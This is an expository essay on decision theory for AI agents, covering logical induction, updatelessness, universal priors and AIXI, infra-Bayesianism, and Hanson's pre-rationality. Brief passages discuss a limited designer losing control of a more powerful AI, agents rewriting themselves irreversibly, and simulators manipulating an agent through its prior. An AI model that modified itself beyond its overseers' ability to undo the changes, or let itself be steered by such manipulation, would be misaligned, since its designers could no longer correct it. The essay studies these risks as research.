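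One traditional argument for the axioms of probability is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets that together are sure to lose that person money. By that standard, though, you are irrational if a bookmaker knows a digit of pi that you haven't calculated. *Logical Induction* relaxes the standard by limiting the bookmaker's computing power too.

The method works like a stock market. A share in a mathematical claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent's probability for the claim is the price at which it will buy or sell shares. The agent announces new prices every day while a slow deductive process proves theorems. By day n, for example, the process might have listed everything that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove in at most n characters. Traders study the price history and place orders.

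In one illustration, a trader buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents each, sells three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents each, and sells one in Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, at 98 cents. These orders cost $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. If the conjecture is true, the trader's position is worth $3, for a profit of 53 cents. If it is false, the position is worth $4, for a profit of $1.53. The trader profits in both cases because the market has underpriced a simple fact of arithmetic.

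A trader exploits the market if its potential gains grow without limit while its potential losses stay below some fixed amount, counting every outcome that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader can exploit the market. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to prepare its orders on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Any computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

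*Logical Induction* proves that such prices exist by constructing them. For any one trader, there are prices at which it doesn't trade. Each day, the algorithm combines more of the traders into a single large trader and announces prices that this combined trader won't exploit. This requires traders to respond gradually to changes in price. Suppose a sentence is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would trade at every price. If its orders instead shifted continuously from buying to selling as the price rose, it would do neither at some price in between.

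Under the criterion, the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" must approach 10 cents as n grows, provided that about one digit in ten is a 7 and no efficient method predicts the digits better than that. If the price stayed near 15 cents, a trader who sold one share for every n would gain about 5 cents per digit, without limit. If it stayed near 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying instead. By the same reasoning, the price of "the nth digit is even" approaches 50 cents. The agent can therefore arrive at a 50% probability without a designer writing it in, and can move to 0 or 1 when it computes the digit.

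But this holds only in the long run. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so one could price a bet that the millionth digit is even at 99 cents on its first day. The paper acknowledges that its bounds on how fast the prices improve are poor, and that the algorithm uses resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions or choose what to think about. A designer who uses a logical inductor has supplied a good procedure for revising mathematical beliefs, but the quality of the initial beliefs depends on details of the construction.

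Logical inductors also learn to trust their future prices more than their current ones. The designer wants this in the bet on naming the parity. In the digit-of-pi mugging, however, the agent can be sure that its later self will be right about the digit and still want that self to pay.

### How long to think before choosing a policy

Extra computing can hurt an agent in a problem called "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, the large box is full only if the predictor expects the agent to leave the small one. In this version, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so it can simulate the predictor and learn the prediction. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more whatever the prediction was, so an agent that acts on everything it has computed takes both.

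The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, but it can work this out in a few steps. It leaves the large box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that was going to take one box regardless would have got $1,000,000.

The predictor expects two boxes because of the way the agent reasons, and it would have expected one box from an agent that reasoned differently. The agent therefore influences the prediction, even though it seems only to discover it. A person might deal with the problem by deciding not to run the simulation, but the standard formalizations of UDT don't include the option of deciding to stop thinking.

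The same weakness affects bargaining. Suppose two players each write down a share of $10. Each gets what they wrote if the total is $10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. A weak player who knows that the strong one will simulate it can write $9. The strong player then does best by writing $1.

Policy selection, which abramdemski proposed in 2017, divides the agent's thinking into two stages. The agent first runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses those early prices to choose a policy, which can specify how to respond to later prices. It then keeps computing so that it can carry out the policy. Before the agent can simulate the predictor, it can see that its policy and the prediction are likely to match, and choose to take one box. This table uses invented probabilities to show why the timing matters.

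| When the agent chooses its policy | Chance the large box is full if it takes one / both | Value of taking one | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it sees any connection | 40% / 40% | $400,000 | $401,000 |
| Once it sees a connection | 90% / 10% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| After simulating the predictor | 0% / 0% | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking one box is better only if it raises the chance of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point. An agent that stops computing too early may not have noticed any connection between its choice and the box's contents, and one that stops too late has already computed the prediction. abramdemski asked for a principled way to avoid the chaos of very early prices without learning things the agent needs to ignore. abramdemski also wanted good policies to have some understandable structure, so that the agent wouldn't be choosing programs blindly.

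Richard Ngo, replying to abramdemski, suggested running the inductor for an even shorter time first and using that result to decide how to choose the policy from the early prices. This might help in some cases, but somebody still has to decide how long the first stage lasts. A single stopping time also may not suit every problem. If Omega bases its offer on the tenth digit of pi, the agent has to choose before it computes ten digits, and it may need much longer than that to understand a predictor.

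The early agent also has to write down its policy. *Predictable Exploration* suggests that a policy based on a small number of key beliefs could capture much of the benefit, but leaves open what a sensible size would be. With two acts, three yes-or-no beliefs give eight combinations of beliefs and 256 possible policies, while ten such beliefs give about 10^308 policies.

Unlike paying Omega for the digit, taking one box here earns the agent $1,000,000 in the actual world, so even someone who cares nothing for impossible worlds can approve. If the digit is even, an agent that pays loses $100, and the payment brings a benefit only in a world that mathematics rules out. Someone could reasonably want an agent that ignores some of what it computes about predictors but refuses to pay for the digit.

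Keeping an agent ignorant of the digit is also hard. One idea was to use a universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor that is never given any theorems. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why a powerful one learns the digits anyway. A short program can print pi for ever, but a program that prints pi only up to the millionth digit and then departs from it must also specify where and how to depart. An inductor that favours patterns with short descriptions therefore predicts that a string that starts like pi will continue like pi, even if the axioms of arithmetic are hidden from it.

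*Doubts about Updatelessness* reports that universal inductors are surprisingly hard to fool with a supposed world in which the digit is different and the agent's calculation changes to match, so that the agent notices nothing. Some suppositions also make no sense for a particular algorithm. For example, if the agent chooses its policy by a standard method of factoring matrices, there is no sensible answer to what it would choose if no matrix had such factors, because too much of the algorithm's mathematics would also change.

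### Trusting an agent that knows more

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, traces the difficulty to the relation between an agent's earlier and later selves. An agent that is updateless only about observations can choose a complete policy at the start, and it understands what it has chosen. Its later selves follow that policy without thinking.

Mathematical knowledge changes this, because the later selves are smarter than the one that chose the policy. The early agent isn't powerful enough to specify a response to every theorem its successors might prove, so it has to choose a complicated program and hand over control without fully understanding it. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* compares this to other cases where a limited agent directs a more powerful one. The limited agent starts out in control because it designs the powerful one, but it has trouble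 staying in control. In most applications, the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI.

The early self must trust the later self to use the new mathematics for the early self's purposes. The later self must trust the early self enough to go along with a decision it made when it knew less, even when the later self can prove that the decision loses $100.

Having the early agent demand a proof that its successor will behave well wouldn't be enough. Demski and colleagues recount that earlier work on agents that must prove their actions meet some standard ran into Löb's theorem, which prevents a consistent formal system from proving in general that whatever it proves is true. Stuart Armstrong noticed that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and Demski and colleagues build on that. Logical inductors have a form of self-trust for a similar reason.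 But an early agent can expect its successor's beliefs to be accurate without any assurance that the successor will act on the early agent's behalf.

### Wrong about mathematics for ever

The 2025 critique *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* discusses how far back an updateless agent should go for its probabilities. One answer is as far as possible, perhaps to before the agent existed, in case somebody reasoned about its program when deciding whether to create it. But an agent that judges its policies from that standpoint uses nothing that anyone has learned about the universe, and it is hard to say which priors it could safely rely on.

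Another answer is to start from the moment the agent begins running, or shortly afterwards, once it knows some basic facts. The critique's next question is why the agent doesn't simply make its commitments then. It must be because a new agent can't think through every possible commitment at once. So on this view, UDT was already partly a theory about limited computing power.

An agent with limited computing power is uncertain about mathematics too, so it seems natural to treat its mathematical beliefs like its other beliefs. The critic accepts that this is elegant but argues that it makes the original problem much worse. A bad prior matters less for an ordinary Bayesian agent, which usually corrects it as evidence comes in. The critic would not build a robot that keeps its early mathematical beliefs, because it could follow a stupid strategy for ever "simply because it at one point was wrong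 about math".

The digit of pi is a mild example, because the designer's 50% was a reasonable estimate. The table above contains a worse one, in which an agent that saw no connection between its policy and the prediction would choose to take both boxes. If it was bound to that choice, it would keep taking both even after proving that the connection existed. Policy selection could avoid this, but only if the early agent thought to include watching for such a proof in its policy.

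The critique mentions one possible repair, a prior under which nearly all commitments look bad until the agent has become smart, but nobody has yet shown how to construct one. The critique also proposes an alternative, usually called "Son of EDT", in which the agent uses evidential decision theory to choose its future policy based on everything it knows at the time. An agent that expects to meet Omega commits to paying if it hasn't yet computed the digit, but not if it already knows that the digit is even. A human designer would do the same in each position. This approach would also handle the Newcomb problems that the agent foresees.

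Letting the agent rewrite itself from the moment it is created also has problems. The agent may make permanent commitments while it still knows almost nothing, but it uses whatever mathematics it knows each time it rewrites itself, and it might have to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should. The critique recommends not letting a new agent modify itself unless somebody can safely undo the changes and restart it. Even then, a long series of changes could produce a policy that nobody understands.

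A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* raises a related objection. The commenter grants that updatelessness is exactly right for someone who has a prior and only wants to maximize expected value by it, but still expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, because they can get stuck with a bad prior and may fail to coordinate with one another.

An intermediate option is to keep the original probabilities for observations but use all the mathematics the agent has computed. This agent pays Omega when the bet is on a coin and refuses when it is on a digit of pi, and it doesn't have to keep acting on an old mathematical mistake. If it foresees a mugging over a digit it hasn't computed, it can still build a successor that pays. It does badly against a predictor it has already simulated, and in the $10 game it ends up with $1. Muggings over actual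 digits of pi are presumably rare, so how much the agent loses under this option depends mostly on how often it will bargain with others that can predict how it reasons.

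## The universal prior: giving every computable world some weight

In the cases so far, designers have supplied particular numbers, such as 50% for a coin or a digit of pi. They could instead supply a rule. The best known is the universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in 1964. It gives some weight to every world that a computer program could generate, and more weight to worlds that need only a short program.

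### How program length sets a world's weight

If a computer reads its program as a string of 0s and 1s, and somebody chooses the bits by tossing a fair coin, a particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^−L. This probability is the program's weight. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. For example, the programs 0, 10 and 110 have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 7/8.

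The Kolmogorov complexity of a world w, written K(w), is the length of the shortest program that generates it. The standard universal prior is

weight(w) = 2^(−K(w))

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use the term more broadly. For them, a universal prior is any assignment that gives every computable world a positive weight, with a total of at most 1. (Their class of worlds is slightly wider than the computable ones, because it includes worlds whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.)

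The rule favours simple patterns without anybody having to list them. A program that makes every raven black can be very short. A program that makes every raven black except the millionth must also specify the number one million, which takes about 20 more bits, so that world gets roughly a millionth of the weight of the all-black one. An agent with this prior that has seen a hundred black ravens will expect the next one to be black.

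The designer can write the rule down in one line, but a real agent can only approximate these weights. To calculate them exactly, it would have to find the shortest program for each world by running all the candidates. Some of those run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify them in advance.

### The designer still chooses a machine

Because a program's length depends on the programming language, the designer has to choose a reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Any such machine can imitate any other by first reading a translator. If the translators between two machines take at most c bits in either direction, a world's shortest program on one machine is at most c bits longer than on the other.

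If c is 20, a world's weight can differ between the two machines by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. The odds between two worlds can differ by 2^40, or about a trillion, because one world's weight may rise by a factor of 2^20 on the second machine while the other's falls by the same factor. Twenty bits is also small, since a translator between two ordinary programming languages would usually take thousands.

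A predictor recovers from this surprisingly well. Suppose we charge it a loss of −log₂ p whenever it gave probability p to what happened. The total loss over a whole sequence x is then −log₂ of the probability it gave to x at the start. Let M₁ and M₂ be the probabilities from the two machines. Since every program for the second machine also works on the first with a c-bit translator in front,

M₁(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M₂(x)

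so −log₂ M₁(x) ≤ −log₂ M₂(x) + c

Using the first machine adds at most c bits to the predictor's total loss, however long the sequence. Spread over a million observations, 20 extra bits is 0.00002 bits per observation.

The recovery can also be quick. Suppose a predictor starts by treating the true theory, which predicts every bit correctly, as a million times less probable than a rival that treats each bit as a coin toss. Each new bit doubles the odds in favour of the true theory. After 20 bits the two are about equally probable, and after 30 the true theory is about a thousand times more probable.

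### Why an acting agent may not recover

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealized agent that starts with a universal prior, updates on everything it sees, and acts to maximize its expected future rewards, usually giving later rewards less weight. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the results of the policy it follows, but generally not the results of acts it never tries.

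The choice of reference machine can stop an agent from learning which act is better. In a small example, act A gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The agent has never tried act B, which gives a reward of either 1 or 0 at every step from then on. If the reference machine gives odds of four to one that B is good, B's expected reward is 0.8 per step, so the agent tries it. On another machine, the programs for the bad worlds might be three bits shorter, which multiplies their weight by eight. The odds that B is good become one to two, its expected reward falls to about 0.33 per step, and the agent stays with A. Doing A gives it no evidence about B, so it never learns whether B is good.

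A predictor with the second machine would lose little. If somebody else tried B and it turned out well, the predictor would lose 1.6 bits instead of 0.3 and know the truth from then on. The agent's mistake lasts because its own choice prevents the observation that would correct it.

Leike and Hutter prove that a bad enough prior can hold AIXI to almost any policy. They call a reward of 0 for ever "hell", with rewards running from 0 to 1. Take any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and a small number ε. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, meaning the average of all computable worlds by their weights. The construction adds a world ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, and sends the agent to hell the first time it does anything else. The new, "dogmatic" prior is

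ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

This prior still gives every computable world some weight, so it counts as universal. ν and ξ assign the same probabilities to everything the agent might see while it follows π, so the ratio between their weights stays at 1 to ε. After rescaling, ν has weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has weight ε/(1 + ε).

With ε set to 0.01, an agent that departs from π expects at most 0.0099, because it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ. It therefore follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

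Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and π gets only every third bit right. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI gets a third of the bits right forever, while random guessing would get half. But a pure predictor with the same prior would lose fewer than eight bits compared with ξ, because the prior still gives ξ a weight of ε/2, or 1/200.

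A second construction is for an agent that has two acts, 0 and 1, and cares only about its first m steps. The machine reads each of the first m bits of a program as an instruction to swap the agent's acts or leave them unchanged. With m = 1, every world that rewards act 1 has an equally weighted twin that rewards act 0. The agent therefore expects the same reward from every policy and has no reason to prefer any of them.

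These results also affect what it means to call AIXI optimal. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, though AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior meets that standard too, even if it does nothing all its life. Leike and Hutter therefore conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine. Pareto optimality, another old standard, requires only that no other policy do at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Every policy meets it, because for any policy and any rival, some computable world rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

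### Can the designer rule out bad machines?

Dogmatic machines are inelegant, and an ordinary programming language is unlikely to contain a short program for a hell that punishes departures from one arbitrary policy. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but it is hard to say what "natural" means. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the ranking he sought does not exist.

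A designer could instead require short translators to and from some trusted machine. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine easily passes the first test, since it needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary one. In the other direction, the translator must include a description of π. That excludes dogmas about complicated policies, but a dogma about "do nothing" would still pass because that policy takes very few bits to describe. The designer also still has the original problem of choosing which machine to trust.

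Another remedy is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible whatever the machine. To do this, it must sometimes act in ways it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can even meet the standard by walking into a trap, because a poor result may be the best one available once it can no longer escape. Exploration is safer in worlds where no mistake is permanent. In one class of such worlds, an agent that looks far enough ahead eventually acts optimally without any added exploration. Ten years after Leike and Hutter's paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists bad universal priors as a problem for AIXI.

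### If the agent is also updateless

Making AIXI updateless would not change its behavior in any of these examples. In Leike and Hutter's framework, what happens depends only on the acts the agent has actually taken, so the policy with the highest expected value under the prior matches the choices AIXI makes after updating. A dogmatic prior therefore traps both kinds of agent, and both escape at the same point.

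The difference appears when worlds are linked, as in counterfactual mugging. Suppose an agent has conclusive evidence that it is in world A. In world B, Omega would give it $10,000 if it would pay $100 in A. One reference machine gives B 1/1,024 of A's weight, and another gives B 1,024 times A's weight, a difference of 20 bits. An updateful agent ignores B with either machine and keeps its money. An updateless agent would pay at most $9.77 with the first machine, so it refuses. With the second, it would pay up to $10.24 million, so it hands over the $100.

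No observation can bring the two updateless agents' weights closer together, though a predictor would have overcome the 20-bit difference long ago. A designer who thinks of the weights as degrees of caring might accept this, but it would be strange to care a million times more about a world because one programming language describes it more briefly.

*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025) recommends building agents that update at least until they are smarter and know more than we do. If an agent with a universal prior did this, evidence would correct most of the bias from its reference machine before it fixed its policy. But the agent would also give up any bargains it could make only when it knew less.

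### Worlds that no program can generate

The universal prior gives no weight to worlds that no program can generate, or even approximate in the required way. In 2009, Wei Dai objected in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* that we have no reason to assume our universe is computable. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the prior doesn't need that assumption, because it only has to predict nearly as well as any computable method, and a person who reasons about uncomputable physics is presumably still using a computable brain. The prior's total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the predictor's weight in the mixture.

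Wei Dai agreed that such a person couldn't beat the prior at prediction, but asked what would happen if the person used uncomputable physics to extend their mind. They could then think uncomputable thoughts and adopt an uncomputable prior, which might predict better than Solomonoff's. Dai first guessed that a Bayesian agent could not do the same, "since a Bayesian isn't supposed to change his prior". Perhaps it could instead build a hypercomputer, a device that solves problems no ordinary computer can, and the agent and device together would behave like an agent with a better prior.

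This may work in part, because the agent can treat the device's answers as observations. But the agent can believe only in computable worlds, and any finite list of answers could come from a computable world whose program reproduces the list. An updateless agent would keep judging its policies by a prior that excludes the device as it really is. This is part of the wider problem of what an agent should do about a possibility it had never conceived of.

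The designer can't solve this by choosing a prior that covers everything. Any probability distribution P gives some whole numbers a probability below 1/3^^^3, where 3^^^3 is a number with far too many digits to write out. The phrase "the smallest whole number to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3" describes one of them in a few words, so a prior that favours short descriptions ought to give that number a much higher probability than P does. P is therefore not universal, and the same argument works against any replacement. Abram Demski questioned whether short descriptions should be all that counts, and Dai responded with a version that doesn't rely on that assumption.

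Dai also looked for a case where the prior leads to worse decisions than a person would make. The busy beaver number BB(n) is roughly the largest number a program of size n can produce before it stops, and it grows faster than any computable function. The example is a sequence of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on. In each round, betting on one pays 1/2^100 whatever comes up, and betting on zero pays 1 if a zero comes up.

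After the first few rounds, a person does best by always betting on one, and can prove this without calculating any of the later numbers. An agent with the universal prior gives a probability above 1/2^100 to a zero in any round whose number has a short enough description, such as "twice the length of the last run". It keeps betting on zero in those rounds, losing very little each time, but Dai argued that over the whole game it does infinitely worse than the person. Yudkowsky's bound on log loss still holds, so here too a guarantee about prediction does not guarantee good decisions.

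### Reasoners inside simple worlds

A different worry is that somebody inside one of the computable worlds could influence the universal prior. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, whose writer says the argument never made sense to them, traces the idea to a 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the main steps. Very short programs can generate lawful worlds in which intelligent beings evolve. Some of those beings may realize that agents elsewhere use a universal prior, and try to affect what those agents predict.

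They could do this by running simulations. Wei Dai imagines a civilization that runs a trillion copies of our world and intervenes at important moments. The program for the real world must specify physical laws, a starting state and a pointer to the agent, while the program for a simulation must specify the civilization's laws, its starting state and a pointer to the simulation. If the two programs are about equally long, each copy gets about the same weight as the real world, and together the copies outweigh it. The agent would then have reason to do what the simulators want.

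*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* accepts that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but lists many conditions it depends on. The other world must be simple, produce life fairly early and have enormous computing power. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, and may have to coordinate with rival simulators. The simulations also lose weight each time an expected intervention fails to happen. The post tentatively concludes that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice". For an updateless agent, though, that loss of weight helps only in decisions where the simulators' worlds aren't linked to its own.

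One commenter thought the right decision theory would solve the problem, because simulators have no reason to target an agent that refuses to give in to them. Another reader replied that the agent needs a prior to work out what situation it is in, and that the simulators may already have influenced that prior.

### Sets of worlds and the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, proposes that the designer leave some probabilities open. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argues that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world is simple enough to compute, because every hypothesis they consider is that simple. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it can describe one aspect of the world and leave the rest unspecified. For example, the hypothesis "every second bit is zero" contains every distribution in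 which those bits are certain to be zero. The other bits can follow any pattern, even an uncomputable one.

The agent judges a policy by its worst expected result within each set, then averages over the sets:

value(π) = Σ w(H) × min over p in H of EU_p(π)

Here w(H) is the prior weight of hypothesis H, and EU_p(π) is the policy's expected utility if p is the right distribution.

Suppose the only hypothesis is that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.45. A bet pays 10 on heads and loses 5 on tails. At 0.3, the bet is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so the agent declines. An ordinary Bayesian who used the middle of the range, 0.375, would value the bet at about 0.6 and accept.

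In Kosoy's treatment of predictors, the agent's hypothesis allows the predictor, Omega, to make any prediction, but assigns infinite utility to a situation in which the agent proves Omega wrong. If Omega is reliable, this never happens, so nothing the agent sees contradicts the hypothesis. The agent plans for the worst case, which is always one where Omega is right.

| Problem | Policy | If Omega predicts it correctly | If Omega is wrong | Worst case |
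|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both | $1,000 | infinite | $1,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | $4,950 on average | infinite | $4,950 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | $0 | infinite | $0 |

The agent takes one box and pays Omega, as an updateless agent would. In a later version, Kosoy replaces the infinite utility with an empty set of distributions, which represents an event that is impossible under the hypothesis.

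If the agent simply updated every distribution in its sets after seeing tails, it would refuse to pay. Kosoy and Appel therefore use a more complicated update that also tracks the utility at stake in branches that didn't happen, and its result depends on what the agent would have done in those branches. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked how somebody who adopts infra-Bayesianism at 40 should count their earlier life. Kosoy hadn't considered the question, but suggested choosing the policy that would have been best from birth, taking the earlier mistakes as given.

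The method fails when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has zero probability. Suppose the agent can see into Newcomb's large box, and Omega fills it only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box on seeing the large one full. If Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the large box empty, and the agent never gets a chance to prove it wrong. One fix is to add a little randomness, so that every relevant situation has some chance of arising. Kosoy says this works but finds it "a little hacky".

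The designer still has to choose the sets and the weights on them, and Kosoy's guarantees apply only if one of the sets contains the real world. If the designer put every possible world into one set to make sure of this, the worst case would be hell whatever the agent did, and the agent would have no reason to prefer any policy. Untested acts also remain a problem. If a set allows act B to lead either to a reward of 1 for ever or to hell, the agent values B at 0 and stays with A, even if a Bayesian who thought the odds favourable would try B. Kosoy notes that learning guarantees usually assume the agent can't make an irreversible mistake.

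The universal prior itself involves a similar choice. Some programs in the mixture stop making predictions partway through a sequence, and no algorithm can remove them all, so the probabilities for what comes next can add up to less than 1. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider interpreting the missing probability either as the chance that the agent dies or as complete ignorance about what happens next. The second interpretation leaves a set of possible distributions, much like Kosoy's.

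In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, act 1 gives a reward of 1 and act 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the remaining probability disappears each time the agent chooses act 2. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^−t, so always choosing act 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death and no further reward, always choosing act 2 is worth 2/3. Planning for the worst case gives the same value, because the worst continuation also gives no reward. If the designer instead rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, always choosing act 2 is worth 2, and the agent prefers it. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability usually matches a real chance of death, and they find that treating it as ignorance can make the agent's values somewhat easier to compute.

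## An agent that learns how its prior was chosen

A designer's choice of prior has an explanation, whether the designer writes down the agent's probabilities one by one or picks a reference machine to generate them. The designer may have studied the matter, copied a colleague or tossed a coin. An agent that runs for long enough may learn how its prior was chosen, and it then has to decide whether that is a reason to abandon it.

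In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) describes someone who is convinced that fleas sing, then learns that the conviction came from an experiment that physically altered people's brains. It would seem irrational to keep believing it. Hanson suggests that the same might be true of someone who is more optimistic than their sister only because the two inherited different genes.

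### Why standard models leave out the origin of a prior

A standard model of Bayesian agents has a list of possible states of the world, a prior for each agent, and a description of what each agent can observe in each state. An agent can be unsure which state is actual. But the model fixes each agent's prior across all states, so no agent can be unsure about its own prior or anybody else's. Economists call the priors common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows them, everybody knows that everybody knows them, and so on. In such a model, the probability that an agent would get the prior it has is always 1.

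Hanson gets round this by building a larger model around the standard one. Each of its states pairs an ordinary state with a list of each agent's prior. Two ordinary states and one agent with two possible priors give four states in the larger model. Hanson then imagines a "pre-agent", which stands for the agent before it had any beliefs. The pre-agent's probabilities over the larger set of states are its pre-prior. A pre-prior can express beliefs about where a prior came from, such as "I was equally likely to inherit my mother's optimism or my father's pessimism".

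Hanson's consistency condition, which he calls pre-rationality, connects an agent's prior with its pre-prior. For any event E and any list of priors p₁, p₂, …, p_N that the N agents might have,

qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E)

Here qᵢ is the pre-prior of agent i. The left side is the probability the pre-agent gives to E after learning which agent got which prior, and the right side is the probability agent i's ordinary prior gives to E. The two must be equal for every possible assignment of priors to agents, including those that didn't occur.

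People have beliefs before they learn about things like genetics, so a pre-agent wouldn't know those things. Hanson therefore lets both sides be conditional on background information B, such as the rules of inheritance.

### Two designers who both chose 0.8

A mining company wants an agent to decide whether to dig for copper in a valley. The designer tosses a fair coin to choose the agent's prior probability that the valley contains copper, with heads giving 0.8 and tails giving 0.2. The coin lands heads, so the agent starts at 0.8. Later the agent reads the designer's notes and learns how its prior was chosen.

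A fair coin has no connection with what is under the valley. A pre-prior that respects this must give copper the same probability, c, whichever way the coin lands. But Hanson's condition requires c to be 0.8 in the case where the agent starts at 0.8, and 0.2 in the case where it starts at 0.2. No number is both, so the agent can satisfy the condition only with a pre-prior that connects the coin with the copper, such as this one:

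| | Copper | No copper |
|---|---|---|
| Agent starts at 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent starts at 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

These numbers imply that the coin lands heads 80% of the time if the valley has copper and 20% of the time if it doesn't, but a fair coin lands heads half the time in either case.

A second designer orders a survey instead. Half of all similar valleys have copper, and the survey comes back positive for 80% of valleys with copper and 20% of those without. This designer starts the agent at 0.8 after a positive survey and at 0.2 after a negative one. The table now describes the situation correctly, so an agent that starts at 0.8 and reads about the survey has good reason to stay there. It shouldn't go higher, because the 0.8 already includes the survey. Counting the survey again would multiply odds of four to one by another four, giving about 94%.

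The condition can also show that the designer misjudged the evidence. If the survey came back positive for 60% of valleys with copper and 40% of those without, a positive result would support a probability of only 0.6, and an agent that learned this would have reason to lower its probability from 0.8.

Ordinary updating doesn't separate the coin from the survey in this way. The agent that owes its prior to the coin starts at 0.8 and believes that the coin was equally likely to land heads with or without copper. Conditionalizing on the toss gives

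P(copper | heads) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

So the agent stays at 0.8, and if the coin had landed tails, it would have stayed at 0.2. Neither response breaks a law of probability. Hanson proposes an additional requirement, and the agent needs some reason to accept it.

The requirement can affect what the agent does. Suppose digging gains 10 if there is copper and loses 15 if there isn't. If the agent gives copper a probability of 0.8, the expected value of digging is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5, so the agent digs. But if all anyone knows is that half of such valleys have copper, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5, and the designer who tossed the coin should expect to lose money.

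### Why agreement about origins leads to a common prior

Hanson was mainly interested in disagreements between people. For example, two astronomers might have the same data, but one thinks the probability that the universe is infinite is 0.8 and the other thinks it is 0.2. They attribute the disagreement to their different priors. If both satisfy the condition, they must have the following beliefs about what would have been likely if they had each received the other's prior.

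| Priors that nature hands out | First astronomer's probability of an infinite universe | Second astronomer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| First gets 0.8, second gets 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| First gets 0.2, second gets 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each astronomer must think that their own prior would have changed only if the universe were likely to be different. Each must also think that, once they know their own prior, the other's prior provides no further information about the universe. So they disagree about where priors come from as well as about the universe. If they agreed that a swap would have had nothing to do with the size of the universe, both numbers in each column would have to be equal, which is possible only if the astronomers have the same prior.

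Announcing an early version of the result in *Why Common Priors*, Hanson (2001) described two Bayesians who believe that the process behind their priors was just as likely to have given each of them the other's prior. This condition is not enough to force the priors to be equal. The first astronomer could meet it by thinking that the two rows of the table are equally likely overall, while also thinking that nature tends to use the first row when the universe is infinite. To force the priors to be equal, a swap must be just as likely whether or not the universe is infinite, as the 2006 paper explains.

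Hanson argues that the usual theories of where beliefs come from treat people symmetrically in this way. Under Mendel's rules of inheritance, whether a child gets a gene for optimism doesn't depend on whether optimism is appropriate, and a sister's genes correlate with the truth no less than her brother's do. Cultural transmission doesn't obviously break the symmetry either. Some children may learn more from the adults around them, but in Hanson's framework that is a difference in information, not in priors.

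The conclusion also holds for some agents whose priors have unequal origins. Suppose one agent got its prior of 0.8 from the survey, another got its prior of 0.2 from a coin toss, and both know this. The first can keep its prior. The second agrees that the survey tracks copper and its coin doesn't, so it would have to move to 0.8 to satisfy the condition. The two would then share a prior, but it wouldn't be the average of their original priors.

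But sharing a prior isn't enough. If a designer tosses one coin and gives the resulting 0.8 to a thousand agents, they will never disagree about the valley, yet their prior will still have come from a coin toss. So Hanson's result is less useful to a designer than the condition he derives it from.

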